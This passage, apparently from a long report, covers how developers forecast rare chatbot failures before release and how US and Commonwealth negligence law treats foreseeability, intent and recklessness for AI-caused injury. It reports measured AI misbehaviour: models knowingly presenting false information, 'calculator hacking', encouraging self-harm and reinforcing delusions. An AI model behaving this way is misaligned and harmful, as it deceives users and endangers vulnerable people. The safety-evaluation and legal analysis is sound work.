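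Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue (*p* = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would have counted as evidence of an improvement). One reason is that many rates barely changed. The simulation's forecasts were closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But assuming no change worked better for self-harm, delusional beliefs and emotional reliance, the categories most relevant to physical injury.

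The researchers finalized their forecasts in April 2026, after GPT-5.4 had come out but before they looked at its results. They had registered a first set in March, before improving the simulation, and those forecasts did not beat the assumption of no change either.

### The detection floor

A failure that never occurs in the sample cannot affect the forecast. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. This rate is the method's detection floor, the lowest failure rate a test can be expected to reveal. The researchers had about 200,000 conversations each for three of the four models. At this rate, a sample of that size would contain one failure on average, and 37% of such samples would contain none.

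ChatGPT now receives 3 billion messages a day, according to Khaberni's *ChatGPT يتلقى 3 مليارات رسالة يومياً* (2026), a report on a Jordanian news site. At that volume, a failure just below the floor could happen almost 15,000 times a day (12,500 at the 2025 volume of 2.5 billion), or about 5.5 million times a year, and the simulation might not show it. At the earlier example's invented rate of one injury per 10,000 failures, it would injure about 550 people a year.

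The threshold is higher for kinds of failure nobody has thought of, because recognising a new pattern takes several cases. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice any new kind of misaligned behaviour that appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, they could only rule out new kinds with a rate above about one in 35,000. At 3 billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen about 86,000 times daily. The audit found no new kinds in GPT-5.4. In a retrospective test on GPT-5.1, the audit would have caught calculator hacking before release, but that was a fairly common failure.

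For a known danger, a developer can detect rarer failures by sampling the relevant conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, which Williams and colleagues suggest as a next step. Suppose that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. By sampling 200,000 of these messages, a developer could find a failure that occurs in one out of 200,000 of them, or one in 400 million of all messages. But the developer would learn nothing about failures in other conversations, including those where a detector missed the signs.

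*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related question of when to stop looking for new kinds of failure. It builds on the Good-Turing estimator, a 1953 formula that biologists can use to estimate the chance that the next animal they see belongs to a new species. The estimate is the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of animals seen. If 1,000 test sessions contain 30 kinds of failure that each appeared once, the next session has about a 3% chance of revealing a new kind.

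A developer who recalculates an ordinary upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure after every session, and stops as soon as it looks good, will stop too early more often than the stated error rate allows. Li and colleagues designed a bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it. Their calculation works like a bet that the chance is below some limit. The gambler gains a little money from every session without a new kind of failure and loses money whenever one appears. If the chance were still above the limit, the gambler would have at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20, so the developer can stop testing when that happens.

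One test used about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. An automatic grader could reduce the number of sessions that needed a fully reliable label to 896, but it would raise the total number of sessions to 8,943. Showing that the chance was below one in a million would take far more data.

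### Changing users, tools and outside auditors

A developer that forecasts its tail rate from last month's conversations assumes that next month's will be similar. OpenAI found that people double the number of task types they have tried on ChatGPT within six months of signing up, and that over half of its active users now mainly use a language other than English. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates typically varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although updates to the model's instructions may explain part of this. A model's tail rate can therefore change while the model is in use, so even an accurate measurement may be out of date within a few months.

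The sample also excluded business accounts, conversations with file attachments, users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and "temporary chats". If people use temporary chats for what they most want to keep private, the sample may miss some of the riskiest conversations. Because the new model writes only one reply, the simulation also can't show it gradually leading a user astray, though in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

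Agents that use tools are harder to simulate because their behaviour depends on files, websites and other software that may have changed since the original session. Testing an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools, using the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. They then showed a third model pairs of real and simulated sessions. It picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The rate was 11.6% when the imitating model had none of these resources. The sessions came from OpenAI's own employees using coding agents, so the result is weaker evidence about agents that send emails or spend money for the public.

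Outside auditors have a more basic problem, because they can't see the developer's traffic. Williams and colleagues tested whether they could use 100,000 conversations from WildChat instead, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates of failure rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful for a rough check, but even if auditors found no failures in 100,000 conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate would be three in 100,000, or 90,000 failures a day at ChatGPT's scale. Regulators and injured users therefore depend largely on the developer for evidence about lower rates.

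### What a developer can know in late 2026

A large developer can accurately estimate how often its current model produces common, familiar failures in ordinary chat, because it can grade as many real replies as it is willing to pay for. At a rate of one in 1,000, a sample of 200,000 replies contains about 200 failures, and the sampling error is only about 7% of the estimate. Grading mistakes are likely to matter more. The developer can also usually predict whether a familiar failure is about to become much more or less common.

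The developer knows a new model's exact rates less precisely. For known failures above the detection floor, forecasts are generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate, but they can be off by a factor of 20. Even common failures can be hard to predict. The simulation forecast that GPT-5.4 would knowingly present false information as true in 127 out of 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 322. For failures below the floor, the developer can still estimate the risk from particular requests if it knows which requests to worry about.

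No current method can measure, before release, the rate of a one-in-a-million failure that nobody has imagined, or predict how people will use an ability that no earlier model had. A gradual release can provide some of this information. If a new model handled 1% of ChatGPT's traffic for one day, it would answer 30 million messages, and a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 30 times. Finding those 30 cases would be difficult, because a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 1,000 would produce about 30,000 false alarms. The failures would also reach real users, and the developer's knowledge of the rate could later matter in court.

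## Is harm foreseeable if nobody can say which conversation will cause it?

Usually it is, because a negligence defendant doesn't need to be able to predict who will get hurt. A driver who speeds down a crowded street and hits a pedestrian is liable even though he couldn't have known which pedestrian he would hit. US courts consider foreseeability under duty, breach and proximate cause, as Abungu explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026), an article on injuries caused by AI agents. What the defendant must have been able to foresee differs at each stage and, with a chatbot, so does the evidence needed.

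| Stage | What the defendant must have been able to foresee | Who usually decides | Most useful evidence about a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Danger to a group that includes the plaintiff | Judge | Share of users at risk |
| Breach | How likely and how serious the harm was | Jury | Failure rate and injuries per failure |
| Proximate cause | The kind of injury that made the conduct careless | Jury | Kinds of failure the developer knew about |

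### Duty: was the plaintiff in a group at risk?

In the classic American case, two guards were helping a man board a moving train when they knocked a small package, wrapped in newspaper, out of his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded on the rails. The shock knocked over some scales at the other end of the platform, and they hit Helen Palsgraf, who was waiting for a different train.

New York's highest court rejected Palsgraf's claim by four votes to three. Cardozo (1928), writing for the majority in *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co*, held that even if the guards had wronged the man with the package, they had not been negligent towards Palsgraf, because nothing about the package suggested danger to someone so far away. "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed," Cardozo wrote. But he added that a defendant need not foresee the particular way an accident will happen,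 as long as the possibility of an accident is clear. Palsgraf lost because she was outside the area of apparent danger, and the strange chain of events would not have defeated her claim by itself.

A suicidal person who confides in a chatbot has a much stronger argument that the harm was foreseeable than Palsgraf had, because OpenAI's published estimates show that it knows suicidal people use its product. A stranger whom a user attacks is in a position more like Palsgraf's.

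In dissent, Judge Andrews argued that everyone owes a duty of care "to the world at large". In his view, if an act unreasonably endangers anybody, everyone it injures can sue, and proximate cause is the only limit. He admitted that courts draw this limit for reasons of convenience, public policy and a rough sense of justice, and called it "practical politics".

American states still disagree about how foreseeability bears on duty. Arizona, Wisconsin, New Mexico and Kentucky have removed it from the duty stage, according to Abungu, but most states have kept it. Some judges consider only whether the defendant's conduct created a general type of risk. Others, including New York's, look closely at the facts, which gives a developer a better chance of ending a lawsuit before a jury hears it.

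### Breach: how likely and how serious was the harm?

When the jury weighs the risk against the available precautions, the plaintiff doesn't have to show that the defendant could have foreseen the exact injury. Abungu borrows law professor Jonathan Cardi's example of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. Both drivers are equally negligent because they took the same risk.

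By the same reasoning, a developer that carelessly releases a model that encourages suicide is as careless towards the suicidal users who ignore the encouragement as towards those who act on it.

OpenAI's estimates of how many users are at risk are less helpful here, because they show that vulnerable people use the product but not how often it fails them. The plaintiff still needs the failure rate among those users, or other evidence that the developer knew its safeguards were weak.

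### Proximate cause: was this the kind of harm to expect?

The leading case on this stage in English and Commonwealth law is *The Wagon Mound (No 1)*, named after a ship that spilled furnace oil into the water near a dock in Sydney. The oil caught fire and badly damaged the dock. The trial judge found that the ship's operator could not reasonably have been expected to know that furnace oil would burn on water. The oil had also congealed on the dock's slipways and interfered with work there, but this damage was slight and the dock's owner claimed nothing for it.

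The operator would have been liable for the fire under *Polemis*, a 1921 English decision. Dock workers had carelessly let a board fall into a ship's hold, where it struck a spark that ignited petrol vapour and destroyed the ship. The court held that a negligent defendant must pay for all direct consequences, including unforeseeable ones.

The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, rejected that rule in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd*. Its judgment, delivered by Simonds (1961), limits liability to damage "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". The negligence claim failed because only the fouling of the slipways was foreseeable, not the fire. American courts use a similar test. Abungu quotes a Connecticut case that required the injury to be "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk".

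### How general should the description be?

The dock's owner lost because the Privy Council described the damage as "damage by fire". If it had said "damage to the dock from spilled oil", the owner would probably have won, because some damage of that kind was foreseeable. Simonds did not explain how to choose between the two descriptions.

Whether an injury involving a chatbot was foreseeable can depend on how specifically it is described. Suppose a woman with depression exchanges 4,000 messages with a chatbot over three months. The replies gradually become more accepting of her wish to hurt herself, and finally encourage it. She injures herself and sues. Her lawyer says that a distressed user was encouraged to self-harm. The developer's lawyer says that this sequence of 4,000 messages led to this act. Both descriptions are accurate. A developer with a billion users should expect distressed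 users to be encouraged to self-harm repeatedly, but nobody could have predicted this exact conversation, because even if each message could take only two forms, there would be about 10¹²⁰⁴ possible conversations of that length.

The developer's description is too specific to be the test for foreseeability. Every long conversation is unique, so if courts required this much detail, no developer could ever foresee an injury from one. Courts have also found injuries foreseeable when they followed very odd sequences of events. Abungu cites a case in which a collision knocked a railway engine loose, and the engine ran round a circular track and hit a passenger in a second crash. In another, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi.

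A description can also be too general. "Someone was hurt after using a chatbot" would cover a woman who walked into traffic while reading a reply about holiday destinations. The table's test for proximate cause suggests a level in between, describing the danger that made the developer's conduct careless. If the developer was careless because it never tested how its model treats suicidal people in long conversations, then the right kind of injury includes self-harm after such a conversation, whatever the messages said, but not the traffic accident.

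Some cases can still be disputed because the same harm can be described in different ways. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a man's delusion that his doctors are poisoning him, and he stops taking his heart medicine and dies. His family would say he died from a reinforced delusion, a kind of failure OpenAI already tracks. The developer might call his death an unprecedented medical accident.

Published figures support describing the harm by type rather than by individual conversation. A company would struggle to persuade a jury that it couldn't foresee a type of failure it was already counting, as OpenAI does with unsafe help on self-harm. But estimates from October 2025 do not show what OpenAI knew when an injury occurred six months earlier, unless its internal records from that time contain similar numbers.

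A company might therefore prefer not to look for failures. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that ordinary people can't be expected to predict how an AI system will go wrong, so what is foreseeable depends largely on the developer's testing, which the developer has little incentive to do. The legal standard partly corrects this by holding a defendant responsible for what it should have known as well as what it knew. But reasonable testing can miss a very rare failure, so a developer could truthfully say that it had looked and found nothing.

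### Three proposals and a warning

Several scholars want courts to prefer the general description in AI cases, but at different stages. Abungu would change the duty stage, where a detailed inquiry can end a case early. Under this proposal, judges would treat as foreseeable any personal injury that results from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of a developer's autonomous agent. (A misaligned agent behaves in ways that conflict with human intentions.)

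In Abungu's main example, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. In a state such as New York, the developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated this interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and might win before trial. Under the proposed rule, the family would satisfy the duty requirement by showing that a malfunction had caused a personal injury, but would still have to prove breach and proximate cause.

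Developers could use decision trees or written rules, which are easier to inspect, but they choose large neural networks, which they can't fully explain, because these are more accurate and can do more. Abungu argues that the unpredictability of these systems shouldn't excuse developers from liability, because they accepted it in return for better performance.

This is a good reason to hold developers responsible for the risks they take, but it doesn't show that taking them was careless. No decision tree can converse like a modern chatbot, so the practical alternative may be no chatbot. Abungu's rule leaves the jury to decide whether the developer was careless. It also covers only agents that work with little or no supervision, although the argument about opacity applies equally to chatbots.

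Abungu describes two other views. In 2024 Gabriel Weil proposed reading foreseeability broadly when deciding proximate cause, so that a developer would be liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was a surprise. This wouldn't help a plaintiff whose case a judge had already dismissed for lack of duty. In 2025 Maarten Herbosch argued that negligence law needs only modest changes, because a developer or user can already be liable if the category of harm was foreseeable.

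Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that courts may not agree on any of this. States have already reached very different conclusions about whether gun manufacturers are liable for mass shootings. Two families with nearly identical transcripts could therefore get opposite results in neighbouring states.

### Is everything foreseeable at a billion users?

A broad description makes hindsight more persuasive. To a jury that has read the whole transcript, the ending may look inevitable. As Simonds put it, "After the event even a fool is wise." US courts try to avoid this by focusing on what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. A forecast the developer made before release can help, because hindsight cannot have affected it. It might even help the developer, if it was low and the method was sound.

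Liability could also become very large. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for widespread harm because the liability would otherwise be "enormous" or "indeterminate". Abungu's proposal excludes purely financial losses, but a chatbot's users could still injure any number of other people.

The objection most specific to AI is that, with enough users, every kind of harm is foreseeable. Some people will cut themselves while following a chatbot's recipe, and others will fall downstairs while reading its replies. Amazon raised a similar problem in *Ruth Scott et al. v. Amazon.com, Inc*, a lawsuit over customers who had bought a poison on its website and used it for suicide. According to Whitener (2026), the company argued that there was no principled way to decide "what frequency of misuse triggers the duty" to stop selling a product.

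The breach stage largely resolves this. A developer can foresee the cut fingers but can do little about them beyond giving sensible cooking instructions, so it has not been careless. Encouraging suicide is different, because the harm is grave and the developer can train the model to respond better to suicidal users, test long conversations and direct people to help. The legal scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, whom Abungu cites, similarly think that in many older cases where courts found no duty, the defendant did owe a duty but had not breached it.

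In practice, the breach stage protects careful developers less completely. A jury normally decides breach, so a careful developer may have to pay for years of litigation, or settle, in a case that a judge could have dismissed at the duty stage. Different juries may also accept different failure rates, and neither *Palsgraf* nor *The Wagon Mound* specifies an acceptable rate.

### When the user makes the final decision

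A developer can also argue that somebody else's choice caused the injury. An intervening act is something another person does between the defendant's conduct and the harm. If a court decides that the act is a superseding cause, the defendant is not liable.

Many states still have a "suicide rule", under which suicide is usually a superseding cause. In Washington the rule dates from a 1930 case about a man who killed himself after a taxi severely injured him. The court allowed exceptions for suicides that resulted from delirium or an uncontrollable impulse caused by the injury, but his widow could not prove either.

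In February 2026 the Washington Supreme Court held that this rule did not protect Amazon. The families of four people aged 17 to 27 alleged that the company had known since 2018 that customers were using the poison for suicide, and that its website had recommended other products that would help them. Whitener concluded that suicide is not automatically a superseding cause, and that a jury should decide whether these deaths were foreseeable. Amazon had asked the court to dismiss the case before trial, so the court had to assume the allegations were true and didn't say how much misuse would be too much.

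The opinion discusses an earlier Washington case in which a hospital knew that a patient was suicidal. The hospital's duty included protecting the patient from that danger, so the suicide attempt could not automatically excuse the hospital. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot developer whose safeguards exist to protect suicidal users. In a separate opinion, Justice Mungia would have gone further and abolished the suicide rule, reasoning that people in overwhelming pain do not make a voluntary choice in the legal sense. A jury could still reduce the damages if it found the person who died partly at fault.

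Amazon also said it did not know these particular customers were likely to misuse the product. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which filed a brief in the case, disagrees in *Washington Supreme Court Allows Suicide Kit Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed*, citing how much data Amazon collects about its customers' behavior. A chatbot developer may have much more direct evidence, since some users type their plans into the conversation.

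### When a user attacks someone else

According to van der Merwe and colleagues, when a user commits a crime against a third party, the modern trend is to excuse the developer only if the crime was unforeseeable. AI companies have publicly warned that criminals could misuse their models, which makes it harder for them to argue that they couldn't have foreseen such a crime. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even when the misuse was foreseeable.

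A developer might also have a duty to act on what a user tells its model. The best-known precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which Lior (2026) discusses in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*. A patient at a university hospital told his doctors he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who questioned and released him, and he later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a reasonably identifiable victim once they determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Twenty-nine states now require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 17 permit them to, and four have no such rule.

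Whether this duty extends to AI companies was largely unresolved when Lior wrote in April 2026. The question is also relevant to a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Lior favours a narrow duty, covering conversations that an automatic system has flagged as dangerous. Users expect less confidentiality from a chatbot than from a therapist, and most companies already have such systems. But the moderators who review flagged conversations are not psychiatrists, and even psychiatrists find violence hard to predict.

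Many threats also have no identifiable victim. OpenAI suspended a Canadian user's account in June 2025 but did not contact the police, because it saw no evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. In February 2026 the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed nine people, including the attacker. Lior considers this a relatively straightforward case for a duty, because people at OpenAI had reviewed the flagged conversations. Under a strict reading of *Tarasoff*, however, it would matter whether they could have identified who was in danger.

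The number of users makes false alarms a serious problem. Suppose, using invented rates, that one in a million of a chatbot's billion users is planning an attack, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. It would flag 900 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones. If every flag were reported to the police, more than 99% of the reports would be mistaken. Human reviewers could remove many of these, but they would have to read a large number of private conversations.

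Lior would consider extending the duty to users who may harm themselves, perhaps by asking them to name an emergency contact. This would at least solve the problem of identifying the victim. A broad duty could tempt companies to stop monitoring conversations to avoid learning of dangers, though Lior expects courts to reject such wilful blindness.

### Can a developer blame the AI?

A developer might instead argue that the model was the intervening actor because it behaved autonomously. California has barred this defence since January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. *California AB 316* (2025) prohibits a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from asserting that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

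The law changes little else about the case. It does not create a new duty or make harm from AI foreseeable by definition, and it expressly allows evidence about causation and foreseeability. The developer of the hospital agent could not argue that the agent made the decision by itself, but it could argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen that kind of scheduling error. Both arguments may rely on the same evidence, such as an engineer's testimony that nobody expected the agent to behave as it did, so courts will have to decide which argument the testimony supports. The developer may also present evidence that someone else was partly at fault, such as the hospital that relied on the agent without checking its decisions.

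## Does knowing that some users will be hurt make release reckless or intentional?

A developer with a billion users can be almost sure that its model will hurt someone, and tort law sometimes treats near-certainty as intent. Under section 1 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm*, people intend a result if they act to bring it about or act knowing that it is substantially certain to follow.

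The classic example is *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955). Five-year-old Brian Dailey moved a lawn chair from where Ruth Garratt was about to sit, and she fell and broke her hip. The trial judge found that Brian hadn't meant to hurt her. The Washington Supreme Court held that he had still committed battery, an intentional tort, if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been.

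A developer may be far more certain than Brian was that someone would be hurt. In the earlier invented example, a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users caused about 94 injuries a year. If those injuries were independent, the chance of a year without any would be less than one in 10⁴⁰. A finding of intent would be costly because many liability insurance policies exclude intended harm, and in many states the victim's own carelessness doesn't reduce the damages for such harm.

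Applied literally, though, the rule would treat skyscraper builders, railways and vaccine makers as intentional wrongdoers, because they all know that their work will eventually injure somebody. The Restatement's commentary avoids this by limiting the rule to defendants who know they will harm a particular victim, or someone in a small class of potential victims in a localized area.

Courts had already made a similar distinction. In *Shaw v. Brown & Williamson* (1997), a truck driver who developed lung cancer after sharing a cab with a smoker sued a cigarette maker for battery. A federal court in Maryland rejected the claim because the company knew only that smoke would reach some non-smokers, not that it would reach any particular one. In *Bradley v. American Smelting* (1985), the operator of a copper smelter near Tacoma knew that the smelter's chimney was dropping metal particles on an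 island about four miles away. The Washington Supreme Court found that the company had the intent required for trespass, even though it did not want to harm the islanders. A chatbot's users are much more like the non-smokers than the islanders, because the developer knows that some of them will be hurt but not which ones.

### Individualized and statistical knowledge

In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the law professor Kenneth Simons distinguishes between knowing that an act will harm a particular person (individualized knowledge) and knowing that an activity will harm someone, without knowing whom (statistical knowledge). A construction company that expects one death while building a tower may have done nothing wrong, but a foreman who pours concrete knowing that a worker is trapped below has done something close to murder, even though one person dies in both cases.

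Simons defends the different treatment on two main grounds. One is that a risk concentrated on one person is much harder to justify than small risks spread over many people. The other is that an actor doesn't become as culpable as a knowing killer just by repeating a low-risk act many times. If 100 small builders each put up one tower, perhaps none would expect a death. A single company that built all 100 just as carefully would expect several, and calling those deaths intentional would penalise it for its size.

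But the moral problem remains at scale. *Against the Odds* (Helmreich and Pritchard, 2021) credits Simons with showing that companies with statistical knowledge that some people will be harmed are hard to distinguish ethically from people who knowingly harm a particular person, even if the legal distinction is defensible.

Some cases fall between the two kinds of knowledge. Helmreich and Pritchard imagine a snack that kills anyone with a rare gene, which one person in a million has and no test can detect. The average risk is tiny, but anyone with the gene who eats the snack will die. The seller's knowledge is statistical only because the seller can't identify those people.

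Suicidal users of a chatbot are also a minority who bear most of the danger, but they are easier to find because some of them describe their plans to the model. If a developer's staff read a conversation in which the model is encouraging a user to commit suicide, and they let it continue, they know who is in danger. They still don't know that injury is substantially certain, because most people in that position would not act on the encouragement (in the invented example, one failure in 10,000 caused an injury).

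A developer will rarely meet the Restatement's test for intent, because it can be certain that some users will be hurt, or know about one user's situation, but will seldom be certain that a particular user will be hurt. Its conduct towards that user could still be reckless.

### Can a company take care not to hurt people it expects to hurt?

Taking care not to hurt people normally involves trying not to hurt them. Helmreich and Pritchard ask what this can mean for an "aggregative agent", their term for a company or public body that operates at a scale that makes it statistically certain to injure someone.

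They argue that a low probability of harm can't show that such an agent took care. Their example is two bus companies whose brakes fail in a rare combination of temperature, air pressure and humidity, which affects at most one ride in 10,000. The first company, Breakout, would lose almost half its profits if it bought safer brakes. It has also acquired a car service, and it hopes for occasional bus accidents because they send passengers to its cars. The second, Flakeout, has researchers who think they can replace the brakes at no cost, but its board won't listen to them. Both companies have the same accident rate as a conscientious company with the same brakes.

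Existing law can probably deal with both Breakout and Flakeout. Breakout wants the accidents, so it intends them under the first half of the Restatement's definition, no matter who is hurt. Flakeout refused even to look at a fix that might have been free. A jury could easily find that careless by weighing the burden of looking against the risk.

Another of their examples is a bigger problem for the view that care is only a matter of weighing harms against benefits. A train driver takes ten-minute naps on the emptiest stretches of track because he has correctly calculated that being rested prevents more accidents than the naps cause. Helmreich and Pritchard say he would still be negligent towards anyone he hit while asleep, because he had stopped trying to protect that person. A developer might do something similar if it switched off its suicide safeguards in rarely used languages to improve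 them in common ones, even if total injuries fell.

On this account, a careful agent either reasonably expects to hurt nobody or is working to remove whatever makes that expectation unreasonable. A good truck driver can expect to hurt nobody on today's trip, even if an accident is likely over a career. A large company can't expect to hurt nobody, so it has to keep working to remove the causes of harm.

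Helmreich and Pritchard judge whether a company's efforts are good enough by modal risk, which depends on how much about the world would have to change for the harm to occur. Winning the lottery is very improbable but modally close, because only a few balls would have to fall differently. Hitting the winning home run in the next World Series is modally distant for most people, because much more would have to change.

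Suppose Breakout can either buy brakes that fail in half as many weather conditions, or install a system that detects the dangerous weather and brings the bus safely to a stop. Even if both options lead to the same accident rate, Helmreich and Pritchard think only the weather system reduces the modal risk. With that system, an accident means something has gone wrong, whereas the new brakes would still routinely fail in bad weather. They add that safeguards need constant revision, because once a safeguard fails at a regular, predictable rate, its failures are a normal part of the world and the company has to improve it.

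A developer who retrains a model so that it encourages suicide half as often is doing something like buying the better brakes. Adding a separate system that recognises suicidal users and directs them to help is like detecting the weather. But a language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can give one of its rare bad answers without malfunctioning, and its modal risk stays high however low its failure rate is. The separate system doesn't solve the problem for long either. If the developer finds that it misses 10% of suicidal users, this is a regular and predictable failure, and with a billion users every imperfect safeguard soon has a failure of this kind.

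Reducing modal risk could also mean choosing the more dangerous option. If retraining would reduce injuries from 100 a year to 20, and a detection system would reduce them only to 40, choosing the detection system because it reduces modal risk would leave 20 more people injured each year. Helmreich and Pritchard accept that merely lowering the odds may sometimes prevent more harm, and they don't claim that reducing modal risk is always morally best. Their account is more convincing as an objection to complacency. A developer that knows its failure rate and keeps investigating the causes has a better claim to be taking care than one that stops because it has decided the rate is low enough.

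### Recklessness and punitive damages

Recklessness lies between negligence and intent. Under section 2 of the same Restatement, a defendant is reckless if it knows of a risk, or knows facts that would make the risk obvious to others in its position, and fails to take a precaution whose burden is so slight compared with the risk that the failure shows indifference.

| Fault | What the plaintiff must show | Possible example |
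|---|---|---|
| Intent (purpose) | The defendant wanted the harm | An employee alters a model in order to injure users |
| Intent (knowledge) | The defendant knew that harm to a particular person or small local group was substantially certain | Rare for a public chatbot |
| Recklessness | The defendant knew of the risk and skipped an easy precaution | A developer has a working fix for a dangerous flaw but delays it to avoid bad publicity |
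| Negligence | The defendant failed to take reasonable care | A developer never tests long conversations with suicidal users |

Knowing statistically that some users will be hurt can satisfy the first part of the test for recklessness, which only requires that the defendant know of the risk. The developer must also have failed to take an easy precaution. Releasing a model with a known failure rate is therefore not reckless if the developer took every sensible precaution, but it may be, at the same failure rate, if the developer left out an easy fix.

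Recklessness matters mainly because it can lead to punitive damages, which courts add to compensation in order to punish and deter. States word their tests differently. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes despicable conduct in "conscious disregard" of other people's safety.

The number of people at risk also matters, within limits. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit, but may consider the danger to them when deciding how reprehensible the company's conduct was. A plaintiff's lawyer could therefore tell the jury how many other users a model fails.

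### The Ford Pinto

The best-known American case about a company weighing safety against cost began in 1972, when a car rear-ended a Ford Pinto that had stalled on a California freeway and the Pinto caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. A jury awarded about $3 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and a California appeals court upheld the reduced award in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981).

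Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable at low speeds. According to the court, improvements costing $15.30 per car would have protected the tank in a rear-end collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour. A 1971 company report had recommended delaying one improvement to several models until 1976, which would save $20.9 million. The court concluded that Ford's managers had consciously disregarded the probability of injury, and criticised them for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits".

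Many people instead remember a memo that Ford sent to the US traffic safety regulator in 1973 to oppose a proposed rule. Ford estimated that the rule would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and the loss of 2,100 vehicles, with total benefits of $49.5 million. Changing 12.5 million vehicles at $11 each would cost $137.5 million. The Cato Institute's *Pricing Lives*, a review of a book by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, uses the memo's figures in giving the popular account, in which Ford valued each burn death at $200,000 and the jurors learned that fixing each car would have cost just $11.

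The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected the popular account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford's memo concerned fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and covered all American cars and light trucks, not just the Pinto. Ford took the value of a death from the regulator's estimates. The trial judge kept the memo out of evidence, so it can't explain the jury's verdict.

The memo does show how much such an analysis depends on the value of a life. US agencies now use the "value of a statistical life", which economists derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, put it at $9.1 million for transport policy, or about $1.7 million in 1973 dollars. At that value, preventing 180 deaths would have been worth about $306 million, more than twice the cost of the rule. (Americans were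 poorer in 1973, so a somewhat lower value might be fairer.)

### Do jurors punish companies for doing the analysis?

If Ford had put a higher value on a human life and still rejected a safety measure, jurors might have punished it more. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) presented almost 500 jury-eligible people with a case about a car accident, varying whether and how the company had analysed the risk. The mock jurors were more likely to award punitive damages if the company had weighed costs against risks, even when its analysis was sound.

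Jury awards were larger when the company adopted the higher value of life used by government agencies. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to base an estimate on whatever number is at hand. A company that values a life at several million dollars gives the jury a large number to start from.

Viscusi also cites real cases. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors over burns in a Chevrolet Malibu, partly because the company had compared the risk of fires with the cost of changing the design. Another jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler after six-year-old Sergio Jimenez died when the rear door of a minivan opened in a crash. Chrysler had considered a stronger latch, which would have cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents per vehicle. Viscusi thinks jurors compare the 50 cents with the child's death and overlook how many vehicles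 never crash.

These awards are weaker evidence of what companies eventually pay. The judge in the Malibu case cut the punitive damages to about $1.1 billion, and an appeals court threw out the punitive award against Chrysler. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards would be constitutional if they were ten or more times the compensation.

The experiments also have limits. Mock jurors fill in a survey without spending weeks listening to both sides or arguing with 11 other people. Viscusi (2002) again found that mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost, but the size of the awards varied with how the company presented its analysis. MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* considers the original result unsurprising after the public anger over the Pinto. Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* criticises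 related research by Reid Hastie and Viscusi, which claimed that hindsight makes juries bad at setting punitive damages.

Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* may have the most relevant result for chatbots. Jurors made especially large errors when applying negligence rules to unlikely accidents with large losses, a description that fits a chatbot's rare failures well. State judges made fewer errors and were less likely to expect zero risk.

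### The incentive not to measure

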